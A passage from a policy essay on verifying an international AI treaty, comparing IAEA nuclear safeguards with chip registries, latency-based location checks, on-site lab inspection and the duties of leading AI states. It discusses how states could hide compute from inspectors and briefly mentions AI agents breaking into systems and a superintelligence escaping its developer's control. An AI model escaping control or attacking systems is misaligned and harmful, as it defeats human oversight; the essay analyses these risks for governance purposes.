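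It is less certain that governments would accept such an offer. Iran built its own centrifuges even though Russia fueled its Bushehr reactor. Holdren thinks Iran probably wanted an option to make weapons, but also protection in case Russia cut off the fuel. Fear of a cutoff would also give a country whose hospitals depend on a foreign model a reason to build its own, and the easier the service is to withdraw, the stronger that reason becomes. In addition to any promises by suppliers, an international agency could reduce this fear by reserving computing capacity for members that lose their supplier, much as the IAEA keeps a bank of low-enriched uranium.

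## Whether compliance could be verified

Dispersing chips, supervising computing time and limiting training all require someone who can tell where a country's chips are and how they are being used. Inspectors have checked similar promises about nuclear material for more than fifty years. They are good at tracking what a state declares, but they have sometimes missed what it hid. An AI agency would have the same problem. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, but training a model leaves fewer physical traces than enriching uranium.

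### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

A state under safeguards declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then compare the accounts of each facility with their own measurements, using a simple balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure only 517 kg, someone may have stolen the other 3 kg, or it may be stuck in the pipes, or the instruments may be slightly off. Measurement errors matter more in large plants, because an uncertainty of 1% on 1,000 kg is 10 kg, which is enough for a bomb.

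Inspectors therefore supplement measurement with seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras, which record what happens between visits. They also check that the building matches its declared design, because an extra door or pipe could be used to remove material. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviews these methods and asks which would work for AI.

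The IAEA uses the *significant quantity* to decide how much missing material is serious. Its glossary, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which needs more work before it is useful in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

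The IAEA's "significant quantities" of nuclear material allow for losses during manufacturing. Critics writing for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center still think they are too high, and would cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. Inspectors also have to detect a diversion in time to do something about it. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to its report on Iran (2025).

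### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors and reported no diversion. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at a research center they had been visiting. Their accounts hadn't shown it because Iraq had never declared the buildings or much of the uranium.

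Baker finds that nuclear inspections repeatedly missed undeclared facilities and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite being inspected. In every case, someone other than the inspectors discovered the weapons program or the state abandoned it before it had a bomb.

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997. A state that accepts it has to declare more, including some buildings that contain no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit suspicious places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. But inspectors still need to know where to look, and they depend partly on tips from national intelligence agencies.

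Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger rules. That is encouraging, but few states are known to have tried to cheat under them, and nobody would know about a state that had succeeded. The rules also don't apply everywhere. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), in 46 countries without an Additional Protocol the IAEA could conclude only that the *declared* material remained in peaceful use. The agency has had no inspectors in North Korea since April 2009 and follows the country's program through satellite images and public information.

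An AI agency that audited only declared data centers would repeat the mistake made in Iraq, where nuclear inspectors checked only what the government had declared. The agency would also need ways to search for undeclared data centers and the right to enter them.

### A significant quantity of chips

The agency would have to decide how many missing chips should worry it. The formula for training time can be turned around to give this number:

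number of chips = total FLOP / (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds available)

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. About 80 H100s could therefore perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, the most that the MIRI agreement would allow in one training run. About 8,000 could perform 10^26, the size at which Belfield wants regulators to step in.

Inspectors would find 8,000 H100s much easier to detect than 80. Eighty fit in ten servers and use about 100 kW, which many commercial buildings could supply. Eight thousand fill 1,000 servers and need about 10 MW, enough to stand out in a power company's records. An agency could lose track of ten servers and still enforce Belfield's threshold, but not a universal halt at 10^24 FLOP.

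The significant quantity of chips, unlike that of plutonium, depends on how often inspectors look, because an owner with more chips needs less time to finish a training run. If inspectors checked every month, as the IAEA's goal for highly enriched uranium implies, a hidden cluster would need about 96,000 H100s to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP between two checks, but only about 960 for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

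The number of chips that counts as a significant quantity would also keep falling. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, calls a significant quantity of compute "a moving target" because it depends on improvements in algorithms. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, 8,000 chips today would correspond to about 2,700 next year and 33 in five years. The number would fall by a factor of eight, the same factor the IAEA's critics have argued about for plutonium, in less than two years.

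### Finding, registering and gathering the chips

Inspectors could account for chips in almost the same way they account for nuclear material. Suppose a data center starts the year with 20,000 H100s, receives 4,000, ships 1,500 to another site and destroys 500 that have failed. It should have 22,000, but inspectors count 21,900. The missing 100 could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run within a year, but they are only about 1% of the chips needed for a 10^26 FLOP run in the same time. Unlike plutonium, chips don't leave residue in pipes, and each can have a unique identifier, so an honest operator should be able to explain every discrepancy.

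A worldwide balance of chips is much harder to draw up, because nobody has kept records from the beginning. Epoch AI estimates that there were roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the agency's opening count missed only 1% of them, the missing 220,000 would be enough for 27 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in a year. The count could miss, for example, the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already brought into China.

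Scher and colleagues would search for existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, intelligence, tips from whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Each method covers gaps in the others. For example, a company can leave a data center out of its report, but the building's electricity use could still reveal it. The combination works well for large clusters. For ten servers in an office building, inspectors would mostly rely on sales records and whistleblowers.

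New chips are easier, since so few companies make them. Once every chip enters a registry at the factory, inspectors can check the registry without examining every chip in it. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough, because a frontier training run needs so many chips. The chance of noticing a shortage is approximately

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − missing share)^(number of chips checked)

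If 8,000 of an operator's 100,000 registered chips were missing, inspectors who asked to see 50 chosen at random would discover the shortage about 98% of the time. If only 80 were missing, they would discover it about 4% of the time, and would have to ask for about 3,700 chips to have a 95% chance. Belfield is therefore right about the large runs that concern him, but inspectors would have to check far more chips to enforce a stricter treaty.

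Gathering chips in fewer places would make verification easier, so the MIRI agreement would move every large cluster to a declared facility. Inspectors could then seal equipment, install cameras and watch the exits. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar monitoring under START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Wasil and colleagues describe how inspectors stayed at certain facilities around the clock and checked every vehicle or container large enough to hold a forbidden item.

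Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centers would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. He also thinks governments could accept disclosing data center locations, since nearly all governments disclose where their nuclear power facilities are. But his estimate covers only AI development that uses a lot of compute, so it doesn't apply to a treaty that keeps lowering its compute limits.

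### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by measuring how long it takes to answer a message. The check has four steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and gives inspectors the means to recognize answers made with it.
2. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back.
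4. The server checks the signature and measures the time.

A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. Since it has to go to the chip and back, each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 100 km. If the chip answers in 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 400 km from the server.

Belfield writes that a chip diverted to China would take "a few microseconds" longer to respond than one in Europe. The true figure is thousands of times larger. If the chip were 8,000 km farther away, the signal would take 40 milliseconds longer in each direction, or 80 milliseconds in total. A 5-microsecond delay would mean the chip had moved only 500 meters, a 1 km round trip through fiber. The correction strengthens Belfield's case, because ordinary network equipment can easily measure an 80-millisecond delay.

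A fast answer shows that the chip is near the server that queried it, whereas a slow answer may only mean that the network was busy or the cable took a roundabout route. Inspectors would therefore repeat the test many times and use the fastest answer, and they would need servers fairly close to the chips. In a small country, a few milliseconds of unexplained delay could leave it unclear which side of the border a chip is on. The test also assumes that only the chip can sign the answer, so the key has to stay secret even if the owner is a government with skilled engineers. The test doesn't show what the chip is computing.

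### Checking what the chips are doing

Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data in step, while the work of answering users' questions can be divided among many small groups of chips. Inspectors could look for this difference in power use and network traffic without reading anyone's data. But the difference is becoming less clear, because developers now train models partly by having them generate huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, and much of that process looks like ordinary use from the outside.

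To learn more, inspectors would need evidence from the chips themselves. Baker builds on a scheme by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, in which a chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it was processing. The developer would later have to show inspectors a training run that produces the same fingerprints. A developer that had trained something else would have fingerprints it couldn't explain. The fingerprints don't reveal the weights, but engineers haven't finished developing a way for the developer to prove what it had done without handing over its methods.

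Inspectors could also read the operator's records instead of using such technology. They would learn much more, including what the training data were for, but doing so would expose the operator's secrets. How well inspectors could distinguish permitted from forbidden work therefore depends largely on how much access the treaty's members will tolerate.

### Checking research

A researcher can think of a better training method without using any chips, and test an early version on fewer than 16. A chip registry would not show this. Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and similar sources to enforce their proposed restrictions on research. The IAEA also interviews scientists, but usually to explain evidence inspectors can see, such as a piece of equipment.

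Wasil and colleagues point out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system, and that the Soviet Union, despite having joined the convention, ran a secret weapons program until defectors exposed it. Exposure that late would not protect an AI treaty that could not survive a single failure.

Checks on computing power would partly make up for the difficulty of detecting secret research, because a new method is dangerous mostly when someone uses it to train a powerful model, and inspectors may notice the chips used. But if a hidden team made training three times as efficient, a model that used to need 80 chips for a year would need 27, and the inspectors would still be looking for 80. Limits on chips therefore need a larger safety margin when inspectors know less about research.

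### Copies, secrets and the lack of agreement

Afina and Lewis's objection that AI is intangible is strongest for finished models. Defense analyst Paul Scharre told CyberScoop that one person leaking a copy is enough to end any control over access. Inspectors cannot prove that a country has no copy of a file, so a ban on possessing certain model weights would be nearly impossible to verify. Baker limits his study to training on large numbers of specialized chips, which he thinks inspectors could check more easily.

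Protecting companies' secrets is a more practical obstacle. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against biological weapons inspections for fear of losing trade secrets, and the US later rejected a verification plan partly over such concerns. AI companies have at least as much to lose, since a training method can be worth billions of dollars and an inspector could memorize the main idea. Baker replies that governments accepted nuclear inspectors near sensitive equipment, and that tools that reveal only whether a chip complies would reduce the risk further. Belfield would limit visits to checking randomly chosen chips and racks for tampering with the remote monitoring.

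In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), nonproliferation specialist Ian Stewart agrees that IAEA safeguards provide real confidence about nuclear material. But he thinks states accepted those safeguards because they agreed on an urgent danger, and that no one has yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. In his view, states need to agree on what the threat is before they will act together.

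The Iraq case supports Stewart, since governments strengthened safeguards only after a frightening failure. Baker also expects states to tolerate less intrusion for AI while they consider it a low priority. Opinion has since moved, at least within the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. But Stewart's argument is about governments, and company employees can't admit foreign inspectors.

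Inspectors would look for different things depending on which danger a government feared. A government worried about pathogens would want to examine a model's knowledge of biology, while one worried about losing control of AI might care more about how long a system can work without supervision. Uranium inspectors don't have this problem because governments agree on what a nuclear weapon is.

### Inspectors inside the companies

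In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety accept that tools for checking chips without exposing secrets are not yet robust against a determined state. They think the United States and China could verify a slowdown without these tools by placing inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies.

Under a plan called *whole-lab inspection*, inspectors could enter offices and data centers, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but they could not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes, and inspectors could use AI to search them for signs of a violation. Inspectors would also compare chipmakers' production and sales with the computing power that companies declared, and check satellite images and electricity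 use for hidden sites.

Such access would let a treaty regulate things that could not be monitored through chips, such as how long AI agents work on research by themselves or how much computing power a company uses for its own agents. Inspectors could measure how much a model improves during post-training, and allow training for medicine or safety while forbidding it for other skills. They would also have a much better chance of noticing forbidden research, since a large team can hardly work for months without keeping written records.

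Choussat and Khoja recall that Soviet and American inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases, and conclude that inspectors can certainly check work logs. But counting warheads doesn't reveal how to build better ones, while an AI company's code and logs contain nearly everything a rival would want to know. They answer that states can already steal most of this through hacking, bribery or staff who change jobs. This is plausible for some secrets, but theft takes effort and sometimes fails. Inspectors from China would receive all of the secrets at once, and if the agreement later collapsed, both sides would resume the race knowing each other's best methods.

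Inspectors can also lose access suddenly. Russia halted inspections under New START, a successor to START I, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's limits, and satellites could still observe missile silos. If an AI company shut out its inspectors, it could start a forbidden training run the same day, and satellite images would show an ordinary data center.

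Inspectors inside known companies would also see only declared work, like the inspectors who monitored Iraq's declared reactors. They would not be present at a hidden project or a military one outside the agreement. To detect such projects, the proposal depends on counting chips, as every other proposal does. Whole-lab inspection is therefore a strong way to check declared work, and it is available now, but it is not sufficient without an accurate count of chips.

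A single country could try a version of this verification without admitting foreign inspectors. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, for example, that American companies might have to devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety work open to scrutiny, with independent auditors checking the shares. During a temporary pause, companies might have to devote all of it to customers, which would be simpler to check. Domestic audits would not reassure China, but they would show how much auditors can learn and what they need to see.

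### Which tools are ready

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., September 2025) reviews eleven ways to enforce a pause and acknowledges that some are not ready to use, especially those that require hardware changes. Choussat and Khoja gave a similar description in August 2026. The methods that need the least new technology are also the most intrusive.

| Task | Method | State of development in 2026 |
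|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Sales records, electricity data, satellite images and intelligence | The sources exist, but no agency has combined them into a worldwide count |
| Register new chips | Reports from manufacturers and buyers, with random audits | Companies could begin now, but there is no international registry |
| Check location | Signed answers and signal delay | The measurement is routine, but keys that resist a state are harder |
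| Check use with full access | Inspectors who read logs and visit sites | Possible now if governments and companies agree |
| Check use without exposing secrets | Evidence recorded by the chips | Research prototypes and designs, not yet robust against a state |
| Enforce limits automatically | Chips that stop at a FLOP limit or need a renewed license | Mostly proposals that require new hardware |
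| Check research | Interviews, whistleblowers and internal records | Familiar methods, untested for an AI treaty |

Baker advises governments to build a limited system first and strengthen it later, because every successful nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. International inspectors started with research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. A modest start would give an AI agency trained staff, legal powers and a chance to show companies that it can keep their secrets.

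An AI inspection agency might not have as long to improve as the IAEA did. After the discoveries in Iraq, governments took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol. If training became three times as efficient each year, a significant quantity of 8,000 chips would fall to 11 in that time. An agency that started small would therefore need the power to tighten its own rules without a new treaty each time it found a gap.

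## What the leading AI states would owe in return

Any inspection agency would do most of its work in the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI chips and nearly all of its frontier developers. Other governments would want to know what those two states would accept for themselves, and how soon. The NPT's negotiators postponed the question by asking the nuclear-weapon states only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The results of that approach give other governments a reason to ask for firmer terms in an AI treaty.

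### The record of Article VI

The largest cuts in nuclear arsenals came from treaties that Washington and Moscow negotiated with each other. In 1987 they agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles. Scher and colleagues note that START I, signed 21 years after the NPT entered into force, required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. By common estimates, the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

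States have found it easier to leave these treaties than to replace them. The United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's terms. Because Article VI sets no deadline or numerical target, each of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states can claim to be complying, and other parties would find it hard to prove otherwise.

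The NPT's non-nuclear states have little leverage left over the five nuclear-weapon states. When they agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, they gave up the chance to make its renewal conditional on disarmament. They can still press the nuclear-weapon states at review conferences, which normally take place every five years and adopt a final document only if nobody objects.

The eleventh NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks, without a final document. The parties had last agreed on one in 2010, and had also failed in 2015 and 2022, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Elbahtimy (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that they had never before failed three times in a row, though he thinks an early draft by the conference's president brought them remarkably close to agreement this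 time.

The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) traces the final breakdown to wording about Iran's nuclear program that the United States insisted on including, but also criticizes the five nuclear-weapon states for refusing to compromise. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the Iran war and the five states' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. According to Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), the text under discussion would have reaffirmed support for the treaty and the decisions of earlier conferences, so governments failed to agree even on restating their existing commitments.

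The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). So far, though, only North Korea has left the treaty. Most members have their own reasons for not wanting the bomb, so the five nuclear-weapon states have faced fairly minor consequences for disarming slowly. A similar promise about AI would come under more strain, because nearly every government wants capable AI and would be worse off each year without it. Drafters could strengthen the promise by having the leading states' privileges expire after a few years unless the other parties voted to renew them.

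### Inspection by invitation

The five nuclear-weapon states also decide how much the IAEA may inspect. Each has made a *voluntary offer*, under which it lists civilian facilities and the agency chooses which to visit. A state can leave out anything it considers important to its security. These inspections do not show whether the state is disarming.

The offers were mainly a response to a commercial complaint. During the treaty negotiations, West Germany and other industrial countries feared that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose their secrets, while American competitors escaped both. In December 1967 President Johnson promised to open American civilian facilities to the same safeguards.

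AI companies would have a stronger version of this complaint. A Korean or French developer with inspectors in its data center would be competing with American companies in the same markets, often with a worse product. If only the followers had to open their code and logs, the treaty would put them further behind. Inspecting the leaders equally would therefore protect the followers' trade as well as everyone's safety.

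### Duties under four proposals

The four proposals in the table differ most in how soon a leading state would have to do something it would rather avoid. "First day" means the day an agreement takes effect for that state, which could be years away.

| Duty of a leading state | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | MIRI agreement | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate its own developers | First day | First day | First day | First day, above a compute threshold |
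| Accept outside inspection | Deferred: document checks first, then remote monitoring, then visits | Promised, with the details deferred | First day for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and within 120 days for chip clusters | First day for models above the threshold, by safety institutes |
| Stop larger training runs | No fixed limit, though regulators may later have to approve each run | No fixed limit | First day, above 10^24 FLOP | Deferred until the institutes find an unacceptable risk |
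| Share computing power or services | Promised through the agency, with the amounts deferred | First day in principle, with the amounts deferred | No duty, though parties can normally buy chips from one another | No central duty |
| Pay for verification | Left to negotiators | Left to negotiators | First day, by members of the Executive Council | Left to negotiators |

All four proposals would require the leading states to regulate their own companies from the start. This duty is the easiest to accept because each government controls how strictly it applies the rules, but it can still be demanding. Belfield would have governments check how well developers protect their models from theft, using a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. When he wrote in 2024, no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A country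 that gives up building its own frontier models has a direct interest in how well others protect theirs, because a stolen model could be used against it.

Governments have bound private companies to treaties before. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to its industry, and amended its Clean Air Act after joining the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. American companies are also used to permanent inspectors. Every commercial nuclear power plant in the country has two from the federal regulator, and meat producers can't slaughter animals without one on site. But these inspectors work for the American government. The closest precedent for foreign ones is the 1987 missile treaty, which let Soviet and American inspectors watch the gates of each other's former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh and sometimes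 X-ray the vehicles that came out but could not go inside the plant, and an inspector limited to the gate of a data center would learn very little.

The conditional treaty would defer the most important duty until experts found a danger. If a leading state's own institute had to make that finding, the government funding the institute would have a strong incentive to delay it by calling for further study. Other parties would be safer if several countries' institutes examined the same model and any two of them could require a pause.

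Only the Secure Chips Agreement and Chips for Peace include a duty to share, and neither specifies an amount, so a leading state could comply by offering a training course and a few free accounts. Belfield mentions more concrete proposals that a French government commission made before the 2025 Paris AI summit, including a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries. A percentage is useful because other states can check it. If the leading states reserved 1% of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025, the pool would hold 220,000, more than four times what the AI Diffusion rule would have let a typical middle-group country buy through 2027.

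Paying for inspections would probably be the lightest burden. Baker roughly estimated that data center inspections would cost no more than nuclear safeguards, which is very little compared with the price of the data centers.

### Two vetoes

The MIRI agreement requires the most from the leading states on the first day, but it gives them protection no other party would have. A party that suspects a secret project can request a *challenge inspection*. If the Executive Council approves the request by consensus, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The Council also needs consensus to find that a country has broken the rules. Since the Council begins with only two members, the United States and China, each could block an inspection of its own territory and a ruling against itself.

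A government blocked in this way would still have its satellites, its spies and any whistleblowers who came forward. The text would also let it act on credible evidence without the Council's approval, by sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Relying on this would be dangerous between two nuclear powers. A simple amendment barring Council members from voting on their own cases would help, but neither government has ever accepted such a rule for UN Security Council decisions on the use of force or sanctions.

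The draft makes another concession that would mostly benefit the two leaders. Inspectors could rely more on automated methods and have less physical access at sites that matter to national security. Intelligence agencies and armed forces would probably insist on this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different treatment could weaken the agreement if other parties considered it unfair.

### Why Moscow refused in 1946 and agreed in 1968

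The Baruch Plan, an earlier attempt to settle what a leading state owes, failed partly over the order of the steps. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to stop making them and dispose of its stock once a system of international control was working. The Soviet Union would meanwhile have had to admit inspectors and give up its own program. The Soviet Union instead proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing ones within three months, and setting up controls afterwards.

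Hatz cites a 2025 RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues for the view that Moscow saw the plan as a bid to preserve American dominance. That explanation fits the plan's terms well but may be incomplete. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history of the period Hatz also reviews, also blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb with the help of stolen American designs, and it tested one in 1949, so Stalin might have refused even a fair offer. A fair order of steps looks necessary for an agreement between rivals, but nobody can show from this case that it would have been enough.

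According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the NPT was possible by 1968 because each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that states will reach a broad agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" would look like and what each would gain from restraint.

In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in restraining other countries, and neither had to give up any warheads to join the NPT. The NPT is therefore a much better precedent for a treaty in which Washington and Beijing limit other countries' AI than for one in which they limit their own. To limit their own, they would need a different motive, such as a shared fear of losing control of AI. That fear would make it matter less which country was ahead, because a superintelligence that escaped its American developer would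 threaten both countries. It would also mean they didn't have to wait until they were equally strong, a position the Soviet Union took about two decades to reach.

### Offers that preserve an American lead

Going by this history, the chip proposals would appeal much more to America's allies than to China. The Secure Chips Agreement is one of four institutions Belfield proposes. The fourth would make a partnership led by the United States responsible for most frontier training. America's allies and the largest Western AI companies would pay for shared data centers. Belfield thinks that by 2030 one such center could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

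Belfield's model is the program that built the F-35 fighter, which placed countries in three tiers according to how much they paid. A country's tier affected how much technology it received and how soon it got its aircraft. A similar AI program would turn the duty to share into a kind of contract that the allies could enforce. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines and Taiwan makes the chips, so Washington would have to give them a say in decisions. Belfield thinks the allies could also threaten to build a project without the United States, though the threat would not be very convincing, since several of them depend on it for defense.

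China would have no such leverage. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, because of the risk of espionage and AI's military value. He hopes that an allied partnership with a clear lead would be under less pressure to cut corners and could reassure its adversaries. He also warns that a purely American project might lead other states to race or threaten conflict, out of fear of what it could do to them. Beijing would have much the same reason to fear a project that added Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. For China, the whole package comes close to the Baruch Plan, because China would submit to safeguards in the hope of buying chips later while its rivals trained the most powerful models.

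A universal prohibition can preserve a lead too. The MIRI agreement would hold American and Chinese companies to the same limit, but it would let the Executive Council limit world production of AI chips to replacements and modest growth. Suppose the Council let the stock of chips grow 5% a year. Since 2022 the United States has received about 72% of new AI compute and China about 10%. If those shares also describe the existing stock and each country kept its share, the United States would have about seven times as much compute as China for running permitted models. Even if China received every additional chip, it would need about ten years to catch up.

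The restrictions on research could have a similar effect. The draft would restrict advances in making AI chips, and China is the country with the most catching up to do. It isn't clear whether a Chinese company would break this rule by working out for itself what TSMC already knows. Beijing could demand an exception, or a larger share of new chips than it has of existing ones.

In return, China would have a veto equal to America's over every important decision, and its inspectors would have to approve American training runs in person. Baruch, by contrast, wanted to deny the Soviet Union a veto over punishments. Whether these powers are worth a smaller stock of chips depends on how much Beijing fears the next few generations of American models.

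### Access that one government can withdraw

The leading states could mainly offer most other states access to chips or to models that stay on the supplier's computers. An episode in 2026 suggests how quickly the receiving states could lose that access. Miotti writes in Persuasion that Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of its Mythos model, to the public. The Trump administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models, which forced the company to disable both.

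Miotti's account is weak evidence about the details. He campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and he covers the episode in one sentence, without identifying the legal order or saying how long the models were unavailable or whether American customers also lost them. American law could cover foreign users inside the country as well as abroad, because the *deemed export* rule treats giving a foreign national controlled technology as an export, which can require a license. Scher and colleagues discuss the rule as a way to restrict research.

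No treaty promised anyone access to Fable 5, so the government broke no international commitment. The government may also have had a good reason, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability. But according to Miotti, the restriction depended on a user's nationality, so a country could not have escaped it by regulating AI well. A state that had given up its own frontier program in exchange for access to hosted models would have lost that access.

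The same danger would exist under a treaty that allowed suppliers to cut off access for reasons of national security, and suppliers are unlikely to sign a treaty without that right. Drafters could limit the damage by requiring notice before a cutoff, except in an emergency, and letting an international body review the reasons afterwards. They could also guarantee that an older, safer model stays available when the supplier withdraws a new one, because a hospital that depends on AI can usually manage with last year's model.

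A stronger guarantee would put some of the leaders' property at risk. To discourage states from leaving the agreement they propose, Scher and colleagues suggest placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. Their draft includes neither measure. The first could protect recipients if American companies built part of their capacity in a neutral country that could keep it running after the US government ordered a cutoff. The companies would want compensation for that risk, and Congress would probably object to the arrangement.

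### What Washington and Beijing have offered

American policy in 2026 has relied mostly on voluntary commitments. After Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, President Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of models before release, as Miotti notes in Persuasion. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

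The accord touches on the first two duties in the table because it concerns how American developers supervise themselves and who checks them. It contains no commitments to other countries, and foreign governments have no right to see what the auditors find. Trump also seems unwilling to accept the third duty. In the same week, he vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country would not slow down.

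The United States and China have also begun to talk. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference could matter, because a dialogue about superintelligence might lead to limits on training, while one about AI in general could spend years on trade and standards. The two sides planned their next exchange for November at the latest.

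An incident channel is an improvement after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, because a government that detects such an attack needs to know quickly whether a rival ordered it. But the channel doesn't limit what either side may build. Both governments could next offer the yearly disclosures in the staged path that Scher and colleagues describe. These would cover what each side's most important systems can do, the hardware they run on and the location of the data centers, but leave out weights and algorithms. The disclosures wouldn't slow any company, and each government could check part of what it received against satellite images.

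## One prohibition for all states or two classes of states

The United States and China are holding their AI dialogue without the roughly 190 other governments that would have to live with any limits they agree on. A treaty could put those governments in a lower class, as the NPT does, and reserve frontier AI for a few powers, or it could impose the same prohibition on every state. The choice affects which states would sign and admit inspectors, and how long the other states would tolerate the treaty.

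### The case for tiers

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) call the tiered model "NPT+". A club of major powers would keep the most advanced AI to itself, agree on norms for using it, and compensate the states it excludes. They consider this the only multilateral arrangement for a powerful military technology that has a strong historical precedent.

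Under a treaty with two classes of states, the leading states would give up little. Inspectors could mostly track goods across borders instead of monitoring what American and Chinese developers do at home. Cheating would also matter less, because the tenth state to get a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first did. If something went wrong among the leading states, there would be few suspects. The exporting states could start the treaty with a few members, without waiting for the consent of the states they meant to restrict.

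The NPT's membership supports this case, up to a point. Algeria, Argentina, Brazil and Spain all refused to sign at first, but by 2018 only India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan were outside the treaty. Even so, not every leading state offered privileged status joined quickly. China and France could have joined as nuclear-weapon states from the start but waited until 1992.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe how such clubs weaken. Members' companies want to sell to the excluded states, and members overlook violations by their friends. When the Cold War ended, the strict Western committee on export controls gave way to the much looser Wassenaar Arrangement. A partly effective restriction could even do harm, since a threatened state with too few chips may skip safety work to keep up.

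### The case for one rule

Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. It matters who owns a nuclear weapon because the weapon does nothing until somebody decides to use it. If an AI escapes its developer's control, however, the developer's good intentions no longer help. On that view, no state has a safety reason to keep the right to build a superintelligence, and a treaty that let some states keep it would preserve the danger.

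This argument applies to loss of control but not to misuse. A model that can design pathogens is more dangerous in some hands than in others, so a treaty against misuse could reasonably treat states differently. Even with loss of control, a government might think its own developers are more careful than everyone else's. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody, however careful, yet knows how to control a superintelligence.

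Emery-Xu and colleagues think tiers work best if the risk levels off as the technology matures. If, for illustration, each frontier project had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year, the case for tiers would depend heavily on whether that risk leveled off in later years.

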